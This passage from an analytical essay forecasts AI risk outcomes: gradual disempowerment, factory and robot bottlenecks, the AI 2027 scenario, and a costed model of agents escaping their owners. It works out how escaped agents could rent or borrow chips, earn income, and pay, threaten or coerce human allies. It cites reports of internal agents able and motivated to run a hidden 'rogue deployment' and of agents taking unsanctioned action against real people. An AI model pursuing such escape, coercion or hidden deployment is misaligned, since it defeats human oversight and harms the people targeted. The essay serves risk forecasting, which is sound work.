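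Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it remains one. Governments also spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they no longer need, because pensioners vote. But an election result takes effect only if officials, courts and soldiers respect it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of their work too. Rentier states still need people for these jobs, so a government that used AI instead might become more independent of its citizens than rentier states are.

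#### Changes that reinforce one another

Culture could change in a similar way. An idea has always needed people to spread it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could last longer and do more damage.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes could also undermine the obvious remedies. A government could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the government for their living, and it would no longer depend on them for revenue. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can also spend more on lobbying against limits on automation. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

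#### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as strikes, political movements and changes in public attitudes. People also act on their expectations. Just as a bank can collapse because its customers believe it will, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a political upheaval before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity".

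This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They reply that resistance might fail because the pressures to adopt AI in business, politics and culture strengthen one another, but they do not estimate how likely it is to succeed. Jedlička does not show that resistance would succeed either, and a major conflict over AI could itself do great harm.

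People would have to resist before most of the automation they feared had happened, because a strike is powerful while employers need the strikers, and a mutiny while the army needs soldiers. The harm would also be hardest to see then, since wages and public services might still be improving. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national output and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. Another useful measure would be the share of government revenue that comes from wages, which can be calculated from figures many governments already publish.

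## How to use these requirements in forecasts

A government could stop needing its citizens' labour years before machines could run an economy without any people. An accurate forecast of one event can therefore be wrong about the other, so a forecaster has to begin by saying which event they mean.

### A procedure

A list of requirements becomes a forecast in five steps:

1. Name the outcome precisely enough for two people to agree on whether it has happened.
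2. List the inputs it needs, with rough quantities.
3. Ask whether the AI system, or whoever runs it, could replace each input with something else, buy it, take it or only wait for it.
4. Estimate how long each input would take to obtain, and find the slowest.
5. Write down what observation would change the answer.

In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra describes what can happen without a clear definition. She sat on a panel of about ten people, of whom seven or eight thought AI would probably be able to do everything humans can by 2030. Eight of the ten also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When she questioned some of them about this, they fell back on a much weaker idea of such an AI.

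Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of people who expect powerful AI within a few years. She counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all of its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 per cent. She admits that the threshold is arbitrary, but it gives people a specific claim to disagree about.

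The third step is to separate delays that money or skill can shorten from those they can't. An agent can rent existing chips or break into the machines that hold them, but it can only wait for chips from an unfinished factory.

Finding the slowest input is harder when there are several ways to reach the outcome. If an agent can gather its inputs at the same time, then

time to the outcome = the longest delay on the fastest route

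Here, a route is any set of inputs that would be enough together. Delays add up when steps have to follow one another, such as building a factory and then testing what it makes.

Suppose three inputs are each equally likely to take two years or six, independently of the others, so the average delay for each is four years. If the outcome needs all three, the average wait is 5.5 years, because there is only a one in eight chance that all three take only two years. If any one of them is enough, the average wait is 2.5 years. Forecasters will therefore tend to predict the outcome too early if they overlook a necessary input, and too late if they overlook an alternative route.

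### Which outcomes need a whole industry

Most of the outcomes that worry people do not require self-sufficient AI. The last column of this table is a judgement, and a reader who thinks intelligence can replace other inputs more easily would change some entries.

| Outcome | Main inputs | Self-sufficient AI needed? | Probable slowest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very damaging cyberattack | Skill at finding software flaws, some computation | No | Skill |
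| Much faster AI research | Capable models, computation to run them and to test ideas | No | Skill or computation |
| Agents running outside their owner's control | A copy of the model, chips, income | No | Income, or access to chips |
| Political control by AI systems | Many copies, money, human allies | No | People's cooperation |
| Human extinction that AI systems survive | Mines, factories, power stations, robots | Yes | Physical industry |

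The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 show how little a cyberattack needs to cause major damage. Both were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, and they locked or destroyed the data they reached. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* estimates the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. The worms didn't use AI, but they depended completely on computers and networks that other people maintained.

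A faster research programme needs more resources than an attack does, but its developer already owns the chips. The forecast depends mostly on whether researchers can replace experiments with more thinking, and published estimates range from strong substitution to none. The programme can start before new power stations are built, but the time needed to build them affects how far it can grow.

A forecaster assessing whether AI agents could gain political control should look at how many copies are running and what they control. Cold Takes expects sheer numbers to be enough. It suggests that companies would probably have built most of the systems already because they were profitable, and that the systems could then earn money and recruit human allies. The systems would still need technicians, but could pay or threaten them.

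In a discussion with Lee, Cotra says that AI systems would seem to need self-sufficiency to carry out full human extinction, but this is true only of systems that plan to go on existing. Cotra's estimate of ten years and Lee's of fifty are for an AI population that could outlast humanity, so AI could become dangerous sooner.

### An agent outside its owner's control

Suppose a group of agents escapes its owner's control and has to rent the chips it runs on. Its size for a given budget is

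number of agents = yearly budget / (hourly price × 8,760 × accelerators per agent)

At $2 an hour and 8,760 hours a year, $10 million a year rents about 570 accelerators (chips for AI work, such as H100s). That is enough for about 70 agents if each needs eight.

GPU rental prices vary a lot. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives median posted prices for November 2026 of $1.60 for chips released between 2020 and 2023 and $5.45 for newer ones. The older group includes chips cheaper than the H100.

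| Price per hour | What it buys | Accelerators for $10 million a year | Agents at eight each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.60 | Chips of 2020–2023, November 2026 | 710 | 89 |
| $1.70 | H100, one-year contract, October 2025 | 670 | 84 |
| $2.00 | Round figure | 570 | 71 |
| $2.35 | H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | 490 | 61 |
| $5.45 | Chips of 2024 and later, November 2026 | 210 | 26 |

The number of accelerators per agent matters more than the price. Assuming eight per agent is cautious, since eight accelerators can serve many agents at once. The earlier figure of 1 kilowatt per agent implies roughly one accelerator each, so at $2 an hour the same money would run more than 500 agents. Newer chips also do more work per hour, so the last row understates what they can run.

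Physical supply hardly limits a group of this size. The 570 accelerators and their servers draw less than a megawatt, under a thousandth of the New Carlisle site's capacity. The group would depend on a data centre's technicians and a power company, as every other customer does, and the technicians would keep working whether or not they knew who the customer was.

Money is a tighter constraint. At $2 an hour, an agent on eight accelerators has to bring in $16 for every hour it runs. If the group spends all of its income on rent, its size each year is its size the year before multiplied by

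income per agent-hour / 16

The group doubles every year if it earns $32 an hour and halves every year if it earns $8. Lawful work might not pay much more than $16 for long, because anyone who can run an equally capable model can offer the same work for little more than the rent. SemiAnalysis believes that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, but most of that gain goes to the users. Stealing computation would avoid the rent, but it would give the victim a reason to investigate.

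Even a group or an AI agent with enough money might have to wait for chips. According to SemiAnalysis, chips available to rent without a long contract had sold out in early 2026, and half the providers it asked could not supply even 64 H100s or the slightly newer H200s. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

#### Whether agents have the skills

METR's 2024 threat model for "rogue replication" describes a larger version of this outcome, in which agents obtain money and computation and use them to run more and more copies of themselves. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, measures whether models have the individual skills involved, in simplified settings. The threat model helps a forecaster list the inputs, and RepliBench helps judge one of them, skill.

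AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. Models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computation, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage without anyone noticing.

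An agent can have a high average score across the stages of a task but a low chance of completing them all. If four stages each had a 60 per cent chance of success and one failure ended the attempt, only 13 per cent of attempts would succeed. But ten independent attempts would give a 75 per cent chance of at least one success. Stages where the agent often fails therefore provide less protection if failed attempts alert no one.

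AISI had posted no newer RepliBench scores by late October 2026, but other evidence has changed the outlook. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged it a low-risk improvement with respect to rogue replication. The model could complete tasks of about 2 hours 42 minutes half the time, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes.

METR's next assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), was less reassuring. It covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used inside their own companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge. Such a deployment would need no income if it used chips that its developer already pays for, as it might. AISI has since disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests took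 sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

None of this shows that a group of agents could cover its own costs for a year. For a small group that lasts a few days, skill may no longer be the requirement that takes longest to meet. For a large and lasting group, that requirement is probably income or continued access to chips. This last judgement should change if investigators find agents that have covered their own costs for several months, or if models begin to do well on the later stages of RepliBench.

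### Multiplying too many steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered their 2023 forecast in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to mean under $25 an hour. They divided this outcome into ten steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
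|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Manufacturers make cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% |
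| Severe depressions do not prevent it | 95% |

The probabilities of the ten steps multiply to 0.4 per cent. The five technical steps alone give 1.1 per cent, and the other five reduce that by almost two thirds. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities will almost always give a low number. Ten steps at 90 per cent each would give only 35 per cent.

#### Whether the steps were independent

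Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one is conditional on all the earlier steps succeeding, even when the steps are not independent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their probabilities are conditional in this way. For example, they assume that a world close to cheap human-level AI would build chip factories far faster than today's world and would also face a higher risk of war.

People rarely raise their estimates for later steps enough to account for the earlier steps having succeeded. Suppose there is a one in four chance that AI turns out to be very good at engineering. If it does, each of five steps has a 90 per cent chance of success; otherwise, each has a 30 per cent chance. Considered alone, every step has a 45 per cent chance, and five of those multiply to 1.8 per cent. But the true chance that all five succeed is 15 per cent, because they all depend on how good AI is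 at engineering. A forecaster who adjusted correctly would give the successive steps 45, 60, 75, 84 and 88 per cent, since each success is further evidence that AI is good at engineering.

The technical steps in the actual forecast show no such rise. The later steps might be harder, so this is not necessarily a mistake. But a very capable AI could help to design and build robots, chip factories and power stations, so 46 per cent seems low for the last technical step, given success in the other four. Setting all five technical steps to 80 per cent and leaving the rest unchanged raises the overall probability to about 12 per cent.

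#### How the forecast has fared

Nobody can settle the forecast before 2043, but some of its reasoning is testable now. The estimate of running costs looks like the weakest part. It was based on a brain performing 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. An H100 performs about 10^15, so matching the lower figure would take 100,000 of them, at $200,000 an hour. Agents already do useful programming on eight accelerators or fewer, for at most $16 an hour. Epoch AI's tests showed that they do not yet match a human worker, but their limited abilities appear to be a bigger obstacle than their running costs.

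Lower computing needs would make the production step easier too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought supplying enough chips would be easy if it took about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it took a billion. A wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100. At one chip per agent, matching the working hours of the whole human workforce would take about 14 million wafers. TSMC can process roughly that many a year for all its chips combined, so the task would be very large but not impossible.

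The evidence on learning is also better than they expected, at least for software. They worried that many skills take people years of practice with feedback at each step. In AISI's tests, AI's success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5 per cent in late 2023 to over 40 per cent by mid-2025. There is less evidence that AI can learn manual trades as quickly, and the robot step is still unresolved.

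The fact that no war has stopped chip production so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. With a 30 per cent risk spread evenly over 20 years, the chance of no such war in the first three and a half years was 94 per cent.

People could also misuse the forecast by applying it to outcomes it doesn't cover. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that AI could drive every vehicle, or exceed human ability at great expense, without meeting their definition. They also accept that cost would hardly matter for a catastrophic feat that a system had to perform only once. The low probability they give is therefore no reason to expect AI to be harmless until 2043.

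### Letting capability remove every delay

Forecasters make the opposite mistake when they assume a sufficiently intelligent system can get round any shortage immediately. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra says that people who expect slow change think stories of rapid progress always leave out bottlenecks. She says that people who expect fast change reply that each bottleneck they look into might lower a peak growth rate of 1,000 per cent a year but gives no reason to think growth would stay at 2 per cent. Both sides can be right about particular cases, so the procedure requires an estimate for each input.

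Cotra expects that in the early 2030s, AI will outperform the best human experts at any work done on a computer. She guesses that within another year, or perhaps two, it could control enough machines to make its own chips, although she is very uncertain. But at the building speeds given earlier, one year is only enough to build one round of factories, even in China, which leaves no time to first build the factories that make the equipment. Her guess is much more plausible if companies have already started on those factories, or if AI can take over existing ones.

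#### The factories in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, takes the second approach. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote it with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and described themselves as highly uncertain. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain fully automates coding in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of that year. It then buys car factories and converts them to make robots. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so a tenth of its car factories might make 100,000 robots a month. Total robot output is on course to reach a million a month by mid-2028.

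*AI 2027* describes robot design as extremely fast and treats buying equipment and assembling machines as the bottleneck. But after about six months, its production reaches a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. That is more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière considered plausible three years after robots became able to do most manual work. Superintelligence would therefore have to expand production roughly six times faster than in their most optimistic case, although the scenario's total also includes vehicles and assembly-line machines, which existing factories can make more easily.

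Checking each input separately shows where this is most doubtful. Better design and planning could save a great deal of time, and converting a factory avoids the need for a new building, but getting enough parts would be harder. If only a quarter of the 12 million machines were humanoids with six planetary reducers each, they would need 18 million reducers a year, six times what manufacturers make now. Engineers would also need time to test how long the joints last.

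Wartime production shows how long such work can take even with money and political support. Ford began building a bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, in 1941 and did not reach its goal of one bomber an hour until 1944. A superintelligent manager would have avoided many of Ford's mistakes, but would still have had to obtain machine tools and train workers.

#### How the scenario has fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. By mid-2025 the best model had scored 74.5 per cent on a well-known coding test, below the predicted 85 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Growth in computation was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run, but AI was speeding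 up AI research less than the scenario had assumed.

At 65 per cent of the original pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project changed this range to mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing and staff. Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

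The grading covers only 2025, so it tests none of the claims about factories. A scenario could be right about software and wrong by several years about robots. The grading also assesses only one scenario, and any detailed scenario is unlikely to come true in full. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The chance that every event in it happens is far below 50 per cent, because the probabilities of the individual events multiply. A reader who remembers only the date can easily miss this.

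### What to track

Useful indicators measure the input that a forecaster thinks is slowest. Some of the best already have figures:

| Indicator | Latest figure | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| People needed to sustain today's AI systems | Tens of millions (Cotra's guess) | A large fall would bring self-sufficiency closer |
| Humanoid robots made each year | About 16,000 in 2025 | Fast growth in useful robots would support Cotra's dates over Lee's |
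| Success on RepliBench | Over 60% on 11 evaluations, summer 2025 | High scores at the later stages would make escaped agents harder to stop |
| Lag of open models behind closed ones on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | A shorter lag would leave less time to prepare defences |
| Rent for one of the newest accelerators | $5.45 an hour | A fall would let the same income run more agents |

The lag between open and closed models matters because anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's help. An agent based on one would not have to steal a copy of itself. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and the lag has been shrinking.

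Benchmark scores are of limited help in settling disagreements about forecast dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to take a long time, because they doubt that the tests measure what matters. Direct measurements of AI's effect on work are more helpful. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Technical staff at Anthropic later reported a median twofold gain in coding, but these were survey answers about newer tools and different work. Repeating the trial with current tools would show how much of the difference is due to better tools.

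Cotra and Lee would both watch humanoid robots, but they would interpret some results differently. If robotics advanced quickly but few of the robots were humanoids, Lee would take that as a sign that people were still essential, because he expects specialised machines to need someone working beside them. Cotra would count any machine that took over part of chip or power production as progress towards self-sufficiency. She would also like to see graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoids factories make. If general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer.

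Cotra's most original proposal is to count repeatedly how many people AI production needs. She thinks it matters greatly whether the answer is a million or a thousand, because AI systems that needed only thousands could get by with a small number of people whom they had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. Lee doubts that the number could fall that far while people still did some of the work.

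A single count of the workers that AI systems depend on could be misleading. Suppose there were 30 million, of whom 50,000 had skills that took five years to learn. If robots replaced everyone else, the count would fall by more than 99 per cent, but the AI systems would still stop if those 50,000 people stopped working. The count would be more useful if it also recorded, for each kind of worker, how long it would take to train a replacement and how long production could continue without them.
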